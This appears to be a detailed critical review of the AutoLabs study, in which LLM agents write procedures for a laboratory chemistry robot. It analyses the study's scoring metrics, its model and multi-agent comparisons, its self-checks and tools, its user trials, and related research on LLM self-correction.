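The agents scored high on this measure in every experiment except the imine synthesis, where the average was 0.61. The reference procedure starts with water and ammonia, while the agents tended to add them after the other chemicals. Panapitiya and colleagues judged both orders scientifically valid. When they rewrote the reference to put water and ammonia last, the average rose to 0.93.

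It was reasonable to accept the second order, but the team chose it after seeing what the agents had done, and changing an answer key to match the answers always raises the score. A list of acceptable orders drawn up before the tests would have been more convincing. The team concludes that a single reference is too rigid and recommends asking experts about any deviation.

A bigger problem is that the correlation reflects how far steps move, which has little to do with how much the move matters. In a complete 17-step procedure for the imine synthesis, moving water and ammonia from the start of the additions to the end, as in the team's alternative order, lowers the correlation to 0.75, though the chemistry still works. Suppose instead that two neighbouring steps in the original procedure were swapped: heating to 60 °C and waiting for 480 minutes. The vials would stand unheated for eight hours,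 then warm up and immediately start to cool. The reaction would barely proceed, but the correlation would be 0.998 and the F1 score a perfect 1.

*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) also acknowledges a similar weakness in its scoring, which mainly reflects whether steps are complete and in order and does not yet capture how one step depends on another.

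### Errors in the amounts

For chemical amounts, the team uses the normalised root-mean-square error, or nRMSE. The scoring program adds up how much of each chemical the robot puts into each vial, so it makes no difference whether the water goes in all at once or in three portions. It then compares these totals with the reference:

nRMSE = √( Σ(*g* − *r*)² / *N* ) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *g* is the agents' amount of one chemical in one vial, *r* is the reference amount, and *N* is the number of chemical-vial pairs. If a chemical appears in only one of the two procedures, its amount in the other counts as zero. Dividing by the range of the reference amounts makes scores comparable between experiments with large and small volumes. A score of 0 is perfect, and there is no upper limit.

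To see how the formula works, suppose an agent in the electrolyte experiment treats the 1% stock solution as pure ethylene carbonate. To reach 0.4% in 500 µL, it would add 2 µL of it instead of 200 µL, and 498 µL of propylene carbonate instead of 300 µL. The vial would then contain a hundredth of the intended ethylene carbonate.

Both liquids are off by 198 µL in this vial. The error is zero in the vials without ethylene carbonate and rises by 99 µL with each step in concentration, to 495 µL at 1%. The squared errors add up to about 4.31 million across the 120 combinations of 24 vials and five chemicals. Their average is about 35,900, and the square root of that is about 190 µL. The reference amounts range from 0 to 500, so the nRMSE is 190/500, or 0.38.

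Panapitiya and colleagues report that systems running entirely on GPT-4o made this mistake. The F1 score would not show it, since all 11 steps could be present and correct apart from the amounts, which is a good reason to report both scores.

A low nRMSE can also be misleading. If the agents left out all three lithium salts, the resulting liquids would be useless as electrolytes, but the nRMSE would be only 0.027, equal to the lowest average for any of the team's main groups of configurations. The error is this small because the salts weigh only 20 or 50 mg per vial, while the liquids run up to 500 µL, and the formula counts a milligram and a microlitre as equal. The omission would show up somewhat in the F1 score, which would fall to 0.84 because three of the 11 steps would be missing.

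The effect is even stronger in the calibration experiment, where each vial holds nearly 10,000 µL of methanol and at most 50 mg of naphthalene. Leaving out the naphthalene would give an nRMSE of only 0.002. A low score therefore shows that the large volumes are right, but it is much weaker evidence that small amounts of important ingredients are right. The team could reduce this problem by dividing each chemical's errors by that chemical's own range.

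The formula also covers only additions. In Experiment 4, the robot should transfer 100 µL of each finished sample to the second plate. If an agent wrote 10 µL instead, the diluted samples would be far too weak, and neither the nRMSE nor the F1 score would change.

### How far the results generalise

The team ran each of the 20 configurations ten times on every experiment, for a total of 1,000 procedures. The results therefore give a good idea of how consistently AutoLabs handles these five requests, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle other requests.

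According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a model's average score is uncertain partly because its answers to the same question vary, and partly because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. Repeating the questions reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. In one of Miller's examples, where each answer is either right or wrong, ten runs per question remove 60% of the variance, and unlimited runs would remove two-thirds. If AutoLabs is at all similar, testing it on more experiments could have made its average score much more precise than repeating the same five more times.

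Miller's calculation also assumes that the questions are independent and randomly sampled from the tasks that matter. The PNNL team chose its own experiments and built parts of AutoLabs with similar ones in mind. Experiments 4 and 5 overlap so much that the benchmark arguably contains fewer than five independent tests.

PNNL also did not ask a second trained engineer to write the five procedures without AutoLabs, so there is no human score for comparison. PNNL reports that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully "in every instance" and takes this to mean that it performs nearly as well as a scientist well trained on the robot. But a trained engineer might not score 1 either. In the reference for Experiment 4, for example, the robot caps the first plate and later draws liquid from it without an uncapping step, so an engineer who added that step would lose marks. The caps may be pierceable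 by a needle, but in PNNL's earlier solvent study the robot took the caps off before sampling.

Larger benchmarks show what a broader test could look like. Sivakumar and colleagues built 149 tasks from changes scientists had made to 96 published protocols. At least two scientists with relevant doctorates reviewed each task. The best of nine recent models, Claude Opus 5, earned 59% of the available credit. *LabCompiler* (2026) uses 2,000 test protocols in four categories of equal size.

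Neither can replace a test on Big Kahuna. Only one of the 149 tasks concerns chemical synthesis. Sivakumar and colleagues also selected difficult tasks, so their scores may understate how well models do on routine work. They used a language model to grade the answers, which they acknowledge is an imperfect method. The AutoLabs team's formulas at least give the same procedure the same score every time. A better test for AutoLabs could apply corrected versions of those formulas to a few dozen past requests from PNNL's chemists, for which Job and other engineers have already written working procedures.

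## Effects of the model and the number of agents

To find out which parts of AutoLabs matter, Panapitiya and colleagues compared 20 configurations on the five test experiments. The choice of model made the largest difference. Agents running on the reasoning model o3-mini made much smaller errors in the chemical amounts than agents running on GPT-4o. Dividing the work among several agents had a smaller effect, and a single agent scored highest on the steps.

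### The 20 configurations

In eight configurations, a single agent does all the work. The other twelve have the supervisor and its five sub-agents. The team also varied the model:

- **No reasoning:** every agent runs on GPT-4o.
- **Partial reasoning:** the understand-and-refine agent runs on o3-mini and the others run on GPT-4o.
- **Full reasoning:** every agent runs on o3-mini.

Partial reasoning needs more than one agent, so there are five groups, two with a single agent and three with several. Each group contains the same four variants: no tools or self-checks, tools only, tools with guided checks, and tools with unguided checks. The design is sound because the averages of any two groups cover the same variants. Each configuration attempted every experiment ten times.

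The team likens the simplest configuration, a single GPT-4o agent without tools or checks, to an ordinary chatbot. However, this agent gets nearly the same system prompt as the multi-agent version, without the descriptions of the sub-agents. The prompt gives it about four pages of instructions on Big Kahuna, so it probably does much better than a chatbot given no information about the robot.

The "no reasoning" label is also slightly inaccurate for one variant in four, because the unguided checks always run on o3-mini. This probably makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. The team attributes the difference to reasoning, but GPT-4o and o3-mini may differ in other ways too. Reasoning is a plausible explanation because the largest gains came in calculations with several steps, but a cleaner test would compare one model with its reasoning on and off.

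### Four kinds of error

When the team read the agents' procedures, they found four recurring kinds of error:

- The agents add a solvent in more steps than necessary.
- They miscalculate volumes when a chemical comes already diluted or the user gives a percentage.
- They leave out heating, stirring, capping or uncapping.
- They use different units from the reference procedure. An agent that writes 2 mL as "2" instead of "2000" is off by a factor of a thousand.

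Wrong volumes and units raise the nRMSE, and extra or missing steps lower the F1 score, so a model that is better at arithmetic should improve the nRMSE much more than the F1 score.

### What changes with a reasoning model

Every configuration handled the calibration samples in Experiment 1. In the other four experiments, switching from GPT-4o to o3-mini reduced the nRMSE by 75% with a single agent and by 83% with several. In Experiment 2, where GPT-4o mistook the diluted ethylene carbonate for the pure chemical, the reductions were 82% and 89%.

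In Experiment 4, the single agent's nRMSE fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The reference amounts in that experiment range from 0 to about 1,792 µL, so these scores correspond to typical errors of about 450 and 180 µL per chemical, in vials that hold about 2 mL. An average error of about 180 µL would still spoil many reactions.

The team claims in the abstract that reasoning reduced errors "by over 85% in complex tasks". Only one of the reductions it states explicitly is that large, the 89% in Experiment 2, which it rates as low to medium in complexity. In Experiment 4, which it rates as high in complexity, the reduction for the single agent was 60%. The averages of 75% and 83% are a better summary.

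The F1 score changed much less, rising from 0.785 to 0.814 with a single agent. GPT-4o could usually name the right steps but often put the wrong amounts in them. A user could easily miss these errors without checking the numbers, because the procedure still has the right chemicals in a sensible order.

Weaker models also fell behind on harder tasks in tests of ChemGraph, an AI system from Argonne National Laboratory that runs chemistry simulations. According to Lab Manager's *ChemGraph Uses AI Agents to Automate Chemistry Simulations*, the researchers tested it on 360 instances of 13 tasks. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3.5-haiku, were more than 80% accurate on tasks that needed only a few tool calls, but performance declined as the tasks grew more complex.

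### Partial reasoning and the extra water

Among the multi-agent systems, full reasoning gave the lowest errors in amounts, with an average nRMSE of 0.03 compared with 0.09 for partial reasoning. But partial reasoning had a higher F1 score, 0.86 compared with 0.80.

The partial-reasoning systems made most of their errors in amounts in Experiments 3 to 5. The agents gave the tools wrong inputs, mixed up units or left calculations unfinished. In these systems, o3-mini interprets the request and GPT-4o does the calculations. This seems to help more when the chemist's request is hard to understand, as in Experiment 2, than when the arithmetic is hard.

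The supplement to the preprint by Panapitiya and colleagues supports this explanation. In Experiment 2, a partial-reasoning system without tools or self-checks had an average nRMSE of 0.04, with a standard error (a measure of the average's uncertainty) of 0.04. When errors can't be negative, these two figures are equal only if a single run accounts for the whole total. With ten runs, that means nine procedures were almost perfect and one had an nRMSE of about 0.4. Mistaking the diluted ethylene carbonate for the pure chemical gives an nRMSE of 0.38, so the system probably made that mistake once in ten attempts.

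The F1 scores differ mostly because full-reasoning systems tended to add water over several steps when one would do. For steps that add chemicals, their precision was 0.74, against 0.87 for partial-reasoning systems, because many of their steps had no match in the reference.

The team counted the superfluous water steps in Experiment 5:

| Multi-agent variant | Partial reasoning | Full reasoning |
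|---|---|---|
| No tools or self-checks | 0 | 26 |
| Tools | 0 | 24 |
| Tools and guided checks | 0 | 6 |
| Tools and unguided checks | 26 | 24 |

If these are totals for ten runs, most of the full-reasoning variants added two or three unnecessary steps per procedure. The agents may usually have added water separately for each of the four alcohols, because the vials for each alcohol need a different volume. That would take four steps instead of one, or 30 extra steps over ten runs, which is close to the counts of 24 and 26.

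Full reasoning is probably the better choice for a chemist despite its lower F1 score, because an error in an amount can ruin the experiment, while extra water steps do little harm if the totals are right.

Panapitiya and colleagues are more worried about the cause, which is that the reasoning model disregards instructions in both the system prompt and the guided checks to use as few steps as possible. They call this "a concerning pattern." An agent that ignores a minor rule about efficiency might also ignore an important one, such as capping vials before heating.

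### Steps that neither model supplies

Full reasoning did not help with steps that change a setting, such as temperature or stirring speed. The average F1 score for these steps was 0.79 with full reasoning and 0.80 with partial reasoning. Most of the lost points came from Experiments 3 and 5.

The team blames gaps in the system prompt, such as missing information on suitable shaker speeds and temperatures. The supplement's scores for Experiment 3 suggest more specifically that some systems may have left out stirring and cooling, which the chemist's request for overnight heating didn't mention. The reference procedure has six setting steps: capping the vials, starting the stirrer, heating, waiting, cooling and stopping the stirrer. An agent that only capped, heated and waited would get an F1 score of 0.67, and the two partial-reasoning systems in the supplement scored 0.68 and 0.69.

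The agents therefore probably left out the stirring and cooling in nearly every run. A model with better reasoning can work out from the request how much ammonia a vial needs. But whether this laboratory stirs its imine reactions, or expects the robot to cool the plate afterwards, depends on local practice. The easiest fix is to put such rules in the prompt or have the agents ask about them.

### Tokens and routes through the system

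The team measured computing use in tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models read and write. Token prices differ between models, so these counts are only a rough guide to what each configuration would cost.

With a single agent, o3-mini used 24% more tokens than GPT-4o, which seems a small increase for a 75% reduction in nRMSE. With several agents, o3-mini performed better and used fewer tokens. The partial-reasoning systems also used fewer tokens than GPT-4o alone, and their nRMSE was 48% lower. Self-checks increased token use considerably in both designs.

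Panapitiya and colleagues attribute the saving to the shorter paths that o3-mini systems take through the agents. On each visit to an agent, the model must process its instructions and the conversation again, so a shorter path saves tokens even if the model writes more per visit.

With full reasoning, the system took shorter paths, relying mainly on the calculation and vial arrangement agents and using the other specialists less. The systems with the most accurate amounts therefore made the least use of the full set of specialists, which raises the question of how much the division of labour helps.

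### Whether several agents help

In the journal version, the team reports that full-reasoning multi-agent systems had an 83% lower nRMSE than single agents running on GPT-4o. They call this "clear empirical evidence for the necessity of sophisticated multi-agent architectures". But the comparison changes both the model and the number of agents, so it can't show which one caused the improvement.

The team's other figures allow separate estimates of the two effects. The full-reasoning multi-agent group has an average nRMSE of 0.027. If that is 83% lower than the average for single GPT-4o agents, their average must be about 0.16. Single o3-mini agents did 75% better than single GPT-4o agents, so their average is about 0.04. The figure for several GPT-4o agents comes from the 83% reduction within the multi-agent systems.

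| Model | Average nRMSE, one agent | Average nRMSE, several agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | about 0.16 | about 0.16 |
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | not possible | 0.09 |
| o3-mini only | about 0.04 | 0.03 |

On these estimates, changing a single agent's model accounts for about nine-tenths of the total improvement. Adding agents makes no difference with GPT-4o, but with o3-mini it reduces the remaining error by about a third. This reduction may be a real benefit, but it is only 0.013, whereas leaving all the lithium salts out of the electrolytes raises the error by 0.027.

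The estimates depend on the 83% figure being correct for both comparisons. In the preprint, Panapitiya and colleagues gave it only for the change of model within multi-agent systems. They may have repeated it by mistake when they added the other comparison to the journal version. If so, the figures for single agents would be different.

The F1 scores support the multi-agent design even less. A single o3-mini agent with tools and guided checks had the highest average of all 20 configurations, about 0.87. Across all four full-reasoning variants, single agents averaged 0.814 and multi-agent systems 0.80. But the multi-agent group with partial reasoning had the best group average, 0.86. An advantage of having several agents is that they can run on different models.

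The team rates the full-reasoning multi-agent system with tools and guided checks best overall because it combines the lowest error in amounts (an nRMSE of about 0.03) with a high F1 score. That choice is reasonable if the amounts matter most, but the ranking is somewhat doubtful. The preprint's supplement lists a lower average nRMSE, 0.016, for the partial-reasoning version of the same system, with an F1 score of 0.86.

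These tables do not fit the main results. In them, the partial-reasoning system without tools or checks has an average F1 score of only 0.77. For all four partial-reasoning variants to average 0.86, the two variants missing from the tables would need to average about 0.90, more than the best configuration achieved. The tables therefore probably come from a separate set of runs. If so, the order of the top configurations may change from one set of runs to the next, and small differences between them are weak evidence of which is better.

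Averages also don't show how the errors are distributed. In Experiment 5, the partial-reasoning system with tools and guided checks had an average nRMSE of 0.06 and a standard error of 0.06. By the same reasoning as before, this suggests that nine of ten runs were almost perfect and one had an nRMSE of about 0.6, which is worse than the 0.37 or so that a procedure would score by leaving every vial empty. A user would probably rather know that one procedure in ten is badly wrong than that the average error is small. The team could show this by reporting how many procedures had every amount within, say, 5% of the reference.

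The abstract's other headline figure is an F1 score above 0.89 on "challenging multi-plate syntheses". In the same tables, the partial-reasoning system with tools and guided checks scored 0.90 in Experiment 4, but only 0.75 in Experiment 5, which also uses two plates.

### The case for several agents in long conversations

The team originally used several agents because a single agent lost track of its instructions in long conversations. Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia that the sub-agents have "greatly reduced" this risk. This may be the best argument for several agents, but the benchmark does not test it.

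In the automated tests, the simulated user sent only the description of the experiment and the same short reply to every question. A real chemist might change the number of samples, correct a concentration and ask why the robot needs a particular vial before the agents write the final steps. A single agent would then have much more text between its instructions and its answer. The benchmark may therefore understate how much the sub-agents help in practice.

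The team bases its account on what it saw while building the system, and does not report how often the single agent forgot a rule or how long the conversations were. A direct test would give a single agent and a multi-agent system, running on the same model, the same long conversations and count how many prompt rules each broke.

Such a test would also show whether the problem persists in newer models. If a newer model can follow four pages of instructions throughout a long conversation, a single agent would be easier to maintain because there would be fewer prompts to keep consistent.

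### OpenAI is retiring the tested models

Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison will have trouble getting the models. GPT-4o first appeared in May 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on April 22, 2026, that it would shut down o3-mini and the first version of GPT-4o on October 23. The journal published the AutoLabs paper in June, after that announcement.

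By November, OpenAI no longer listed o3-mini among its upcoming shutdowns, as expected once the date had passed. Two later versions of GPT-4o remain available until January 14, 2027. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, set October 1, 2026, as the retirement date for the first version of GPT-4o. Some customers may be able to arrange continued access to a retired model, but most people who download AutoLabs will have to replace o3-mini before they can use the team's recommended configuration.

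PNNL has not said which model AutoLabs now uses. In its announcement, PNNL describes the system only as "built on an OpenAI model". OpenAI recommends replacing o3-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining versions of GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna.

Newer models will probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but it is hard to predict how much they would improve AutoLabs. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on Sivakumar and colleagues' deliberately difficult biology tasks. That score can't be compared with AutoLabs's results, but it suggests that writing laboratory procedures remains difficult for models much newer than o3-mini.

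GPT-5, which is newer than o3-mini, made a mistake when it designed experiments for robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the model tried to include as many of the available new ingredients as possible and ended up with a negative volume of water. The same mistake is possible in the AutoLabs benchmark's imine synthesis, where an ammonia volume 9% too large at the highest ammonia concentration would make the water volume negative in every vial.

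Replacing the model could also change which design works best. The team wrote the prompts and self-checks around errors they saw in GPT-4o and o3-mini, and a newer model may make different ones. It might add the water in one step and supply the missing stirring, which would remove much of the difference in F1 scores between the groups. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. PNNL already has five requests, reference procedures and a scoring program for this comparison, which should include the single-agent version.

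## Effects of self-checks, calculation tools and past procedures

The PNNL team found that self-checks helped more than calculation tools or access to procedures from similar past experiments. The tools and past procedures improved some experiments and made others worse.

### Guided checks improve additions more than settings

Panapitiya and colleagues found that guided checks, which look for one type of problem at a time, consistently raised the F1 scores of systems running entirely on o3-mini. The checks also helped single agents running on GPT-4o.

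Part of the gain came from removing unnecessary water steps. In Experiment 5, guided checks reduced them from 24 to 6 in the o3-mini multi-agent system with tools. The model seems better at following the rule about using few steps when a separate check covers only that rule.

The supplement to the preprint by Panapitiya and colleagues has more detailed scores for two of the partial-reasoning systems. These are the averages over all five experiments:

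| Measure | No tools or self-checks | Tools and guided checks |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, all steps | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| F1 score, steps that add chemicals | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| F1 score, steps that change a setting | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| nRMSE | 0.044 | 0.016 |

The second system has both tools and checks, so the comparison can't separate their effects. But nearly all the improvement in F1 comes from the steps that add chemicals. In Experiment 3, where the agents often left out stirring and cooling, the score for settings hardly changed.

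One would expect this, because none of the seven checks specifically covers capping, temperature or stirring speed. These scores do not support the team's claim, in the conclusion of the journal version, that an automated system with robust self-correction "excels" at verifying details such as stirring rates and caps. An eighth check for missing settings would be easy to add and would show whether self-checking can catch them.

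### Unguided checks improve amounts but add water steps

Panapitiya and colleagues report that unguided checks, in which o3-mini reviews the whole procedure at once, reduced nRMSE by 37% for single agents running on GPT-4o and by over 50% for every other group.

The team measured these reductions against systems with neither tools nor checks. Every system with checks also had tools, so the reductions include any effect of the tools. That effect was probably small for agents running on o3-mini, which rarely used the tools. For agents running on GPT-4o, the effect of the checks alone may be larger or smaller than the measured reductions.

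The unguided checks also lowered F1 scores, which the team discusses only in the journal version. The reviewer tended to split one water addition into several, which explains the 26 extra steps in one partial-reasoning system in Experiment 5. The team mistakenly attributes these steps to the guided checks in one passage, but attributes them to the unguided checks in its table and a later passage in the journal version.

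o3-mini seems to be the source of the extra steps, which appear both when it writes the steps itself and when it reviews steps that GPT-4o wrote. The extra steps do little harm, so the more accurate amounts are worth a lower F1 score.

This drawback may also be avoidable. The team tested guided and unguided checks separately but never one after the other. An unguided check could first correct the amounts, and a guided check for efficiency could then combine the water steps. Ordinary code could also combine them, since each step is a list of vials and amounts. If the order of addition doesn't matter, the code would only need to join the lists.

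Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia that the review can repeat until the system is "confident that the protocol contains no remaining errors". The protocol may still contain errors when the review stops, and the team acknowledges that the checks did not eliminate the errors they were designed to catch.

### The method and the model changed together

Guided checks presumably run on the same model as the rest of the system. For GPT-4o agents, switching from guided to unguided checks therefore changed both the checking method and the model that did the checking. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that o3-mini's reasoning was probably decisive in improving the amounts. They describe the check as "lending" its reasoning to agents that have none.

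In these systems, a stronger model corrects a weaker one's work, so "self-check" is not quite the right name. Only the systems running entirely on o3-mini use the same model to write and review the steps, so they also allow the fairest comparison of the two methods.

Among those systems, unguided checks have no clear advantage. The multi-agent system with guided checks had the lowest nRMSE of all 20 configurations, about 0.03, and far fewer unnecessary water steps in Experiment 5 than its unguided counterpart. The better amounts elsewhere therefore probably came mostly from the stronger reviewer, and the better steps from checking one criterion at a time.

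This conclusion is tentative, partly because the team's figures for this group are slightly inconsistent. If the lowest nRMSE was about 0.03 (at least 0.025 before rounding) and unguided checks more than halved the error, the version without tools or checks must have had an nRMSE of at least 0.05. The four variants would then average at least 0.031, but the team gives 0.027. Small differences within the group are therefore weak evidence.

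A better test would use one fixed set of unchecked procedures, and each model would review the whole set with each method. All four combinations of model and method would then start from the same errors.

### Research on models that correct their own work

Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether language models can correct their own answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues argued that many positive results came from unfair evaluations or impractical setups.

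Later studies suggest that finding the mistake is often harder than fixing it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 difficult problems and up to five turns to answer each. Without guidance, the scores of commercial reasoning models, including o3-mini, changed by −0.8 to +2.6 percentage points. When the researchers told the models which criteria their answers had failed, most of the larger models scored above 90%.

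Lee and colleagues call this second setting "guided refinement", but it gives the model more help than a guided check in AutoLabs does. An AutoLabs check might prompt the model to verify the units. The model still has to detect and locate any errors.

A reviewer can also spoil a correct answer. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with downloadable weights and counted both kinds of change. If *A* is the share of answers that are correct at first, *r* is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *h* is the share of correct answers that it spoils, then

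change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *r* − *A* × *h*

In one test, Llama-3.1-70B answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts and got 89% right. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and changed 5.4% of the right ones to wrong. Because many more answers were right to begin with, it corrected 122 and spoiled 159. At the same two rates, the review would have raised accuracy only if the model had started below about 87%.

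Reviews lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on these questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics problems. Zhang tried five wordings of the request on the yes-or-no questions, and more forceful instructions to change the answer did more harm.

A check that helped o3-mini in AutoLabs could therefore hurt a newer model that makes fewer mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, possibly because the errors a stronger model still makes are harder to fix.

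The PNNL team reports average scores, which can't show how often a check introduced errors into a correct procedure. Comparing the steps before and after each check would show this. The problem seems less likely for easy requests, since the supplement reports that the system with guided checks still had a perfect F1 score in Experiment 1.

The effect of reviews also depends on the type of task. Stav and colleagues found that reviews worked best on logic puzzles whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. On these puzzles, reviews removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and changed no more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On two sets of harder general questions, they changed up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong.

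Chemical amounts are fairly easy to verify. A reviewer can check that the volumes in a vial add up to 1 mL, or work backwards from a dose to a concentration. But a reviewer can't detect a missing stirring step by calculation, which may help explain why the checks improved the amounts much more than the settings.

Ordinary code can make the feedback more reliable. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write short texts under strict rules, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, a program listed every rule the text broke, and the model had up to eight chances to revise. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI recommends as a replacement for o3-mini.

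Some of Big Kahuna's rules, such as how full a vial may be or how fast it can be shaken, are as definite as a limit of exactly 80 words, although planning an esterification is otherwise very different from writing a text of that length. If a program reported exactly which of these rules a current model's steps broke, the model would probably fix most of the violations. The program should then test the steps again, because the results of the weaker models in the study show that an accurate error report doesn't guarantee a correct revision.

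### The calculation tools and the ammonia error

AutoLabs's tools can also help an agent get the amounts right the first time. To measure their effect, Panapitiya and colleagues compared systems with and without them. None of these systems used self-checks, which could have corrected the agents' mistakes. The comparison included only systems with no reasoning or partial reasoning, because agents running entirely on o3-mini rarely used the tools.

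The tools generally improved the accuracy of the amounts in Experiments 4 and 5, the two esterifications. The team suggests that there was little ambiguity about which function the agents should use, because the team had designed one of the four for these calculations.

In Experiment 3, the imine synthesis, the tools made the amounts less accurate. A major cause was that the agent gave the concentration function the name "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", although the ammonia comes as a 28% solution in water.

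Given the full name, the function should return 14.73 moles per litre, which gives the correct dose of about 204 µL for a concentration of 3 moles per litre in a 1 mL vial.

The team does not give the wrong concentration that the function returned. As an illustration, suppose it used the correct density of the solution, 0.896 g/mL, but treated the solution as 100% ammonia. The concentration would come out as 52.6 moles per litre, and every dose would be too small:

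| Intended concentration (mol/L) | Correct dose (µL) | Dose if treated as pure (µL) | Actual concentration (mol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 204 | 57 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 611 | 171 | 2.52 |
| 12 | 815 | 228 | 3.36 |

The chemist wants to know how the amount of ammonia affects the yield. With these doses, the robot would still prepare three increasing concentrations, and the results might look reasonable. But the vials labelled 12 moles per litre would contain little more ammonia than the weakest samples were meant to have. If water made up the missing volume, the nRMSE would be about 0.23, but the F1 score could still be a perfect 1.

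Other versions of the error would be easier to notice. Pure ammonia is a gas at room temperature, with a density of about 0.0007 g/mL. If the language model that supplies the density gave that figure, the function's result would mean adding roughly 70 mL of solution to a 1 mL vial.

The function's design makes this mistake easy. It takes the chemical's name and uses a language model to work out the percentage from it. If the agent leaves out "28%", the function can't determine the solution's strength. The developers could make the percentage a separate, required input.

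The team concludes that the tools' value depends on how accurately the agents use them, and recommends studying how the number of tools and their descriptions affect this accuracy. In the recommended configuration, the agents all run on o3-mini and probably do most of the arithmetic themselves, even though they have tools. The configuration's low error in amounts is therefore evidence of o3-mini's ability to calculate, and only weak evidence about the quality of the tools or the chemical data behind them.

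Forcing the agents to use the functions might only produce more errors like the one with ammonia. AutoLabs could instead run the functions after the agents have finished and ask the user about any large difference between the two results.

### Past procedures and the two versions of the paper

The team also tried retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and adding them to a language model's input. They gave the understand-and-refine agent the procedures from three similar past experiments, hoping it would learn about steps that the system prompt doesn't explain well. They tested this on two multi-agent systems with partial reasoning, but not on the full-reasoning system they recommend.

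The preprint and the journal version give different impressions of the results. In the text of the preprint, Panapitiya and colleagues report that F1 scores for the system without tools or self-checks rose by 6%, 12%, 4% and 9% in Experiments 2 to 5. For the system with tools and guided checks, they mention only an improvement in the setting steps of Experiment 5.

In the journal version, Panapitiya and colleagues call the results mixed. The average F1 score rose by 0.044 in the first system but fell by 0.024 in the second, where the nRMSE also rose by 0.028. The underlying results appear to be the same as in the preprint, since the tables in its supplement give exactly these averages. The team seems to have revised its account of the experiment without rerunning it, and the later account is more complete.

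| Partial-reasoning system | F1 without retrieval | F1 with retrieval | nRMSE without retrieval | nRMSE with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools or self-checks | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Tools and guided checks | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.016 | 0.044 |

In the second system, retrieval nearly tripled the error in amounts. It became as inaccurate as the system without tools or checks.

More than half of this increase came from Experiment 2, where the average nRMSE rose from 0.00 to 0.08, with a standard error of 0.05. Mistaking the diluted ethylene carbonate for the pure chemical gives an nRMSE of 0.38. Two runs with this mistake and eight almost perfect ones would produce this average and standard error, so the system probably made the mistake twice with retrieval and not at all without it.

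The team suggests that retrieved text can add noise, irrelevant information or conflicting instructions. For example, a past procedure that used a pure chemical might lead an agent to overlook that the new experiment uses a diluted one. With only ten runs per experiment, though, chance could also explain the difference. The results are weak evidence of a benefit in the first system, where the gain in F1 is about twice its standard error, and weaker evidence of harm in the second, where each of the two declines is less than one and a half times its standard error.

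Retrieval helped most with the setting steps in Experiment 5, where the F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.63 in the first system and from 0.57 to 0.65 in the second. The team thinks examples of how to handle timing may have helped the agents. But in Experiment 3, the score for settings barely changed in either system, so the agents probably still left out the stirring and cooling.

The pattern of steps in a past procedure is likely to suit a new experiment, but the amounts probably won't. The team could try removing the amounts before showing old procedures to the agents. The agents would still see examples of how to use a timer, but would be less likely to copy a dose or concentration from a different experiment.

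## Trials with users and the claim of time saved

A script answered the agents' questions in the automated tests, but in everyday use a person answers them. Panapitiya and colleagues ran two small trials with people. Three non-experts answered questions without correcting any mistakes, and their results on the easier experiments were worse than in the automated tests. One expert answered questions and also corrected mistakes, which improved most of the scores, but the finished procedures still lacked some stirring steps and had settings on the wrong plate. The team reports no timings for either trial, so the trials don't show whether AutoLabs shortens the weeks of set-up that PNNL describes.

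### Who took part

The four users were the members of the AutoLabs team. Job was the expert, and Panapitiya and colleagues describe the other three as data scientists or software engineers with minimal knowledge of chemical experiments. Each user set up all five test experiments, for a total of 20 procedures.

The trials did not include the kind of person AutoLabs is meant for, a chemist who knows what the experiment should achieve but has never programmed Big Kahuna. The non-experts knew the software better than the chemistry, and Job knew both the robot and the experiments. A chemist would probably answer the agents' questions better than a data scientist, but might overlook robot settings that Job would notice.

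Besides having more expertise, Job could correct mistakes, which the non-experts could not do. Job's better scores may therefore come from expertise, from being able to correct mistakes, or from knowing the intended answers. The scores measure agreement with the reference procedures, which the team calls "expert-designed" and Job probably helped write, so an equally good engineer with different habits would have scored lower. To separate these effects, the team could let non-experts correct mistakes and bring in a second engineer who has never seen the experiments.

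In the journal version, but not in the preprint, Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that results from a single expert do not support broad conclusions. They also changed the heading of Job's assessment from "Qualitative Evaluation" to "Qualitative expert case study".

### Why the non-experts did worse

For experiments of simple to moderate difficulty, the automated tests, in which a script told the agents to use their best judgment, produced more accurate procedures than the trials with non-experts. Panapitiya and colleagues had expected the two to do about equally well. They conclude that the model may do better relying on its own judgment than on unclear answers from someone who doesn't know the subject.

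This is plausible. In Experiment 2, for example, an agent might ask whether the ethylene carbonate is pure. If a data scientist wrongly said yes, the agent would add a hundredth of the intended amount. With the scripted reply, the agent could still work out from the request that the chemical comes diluted.

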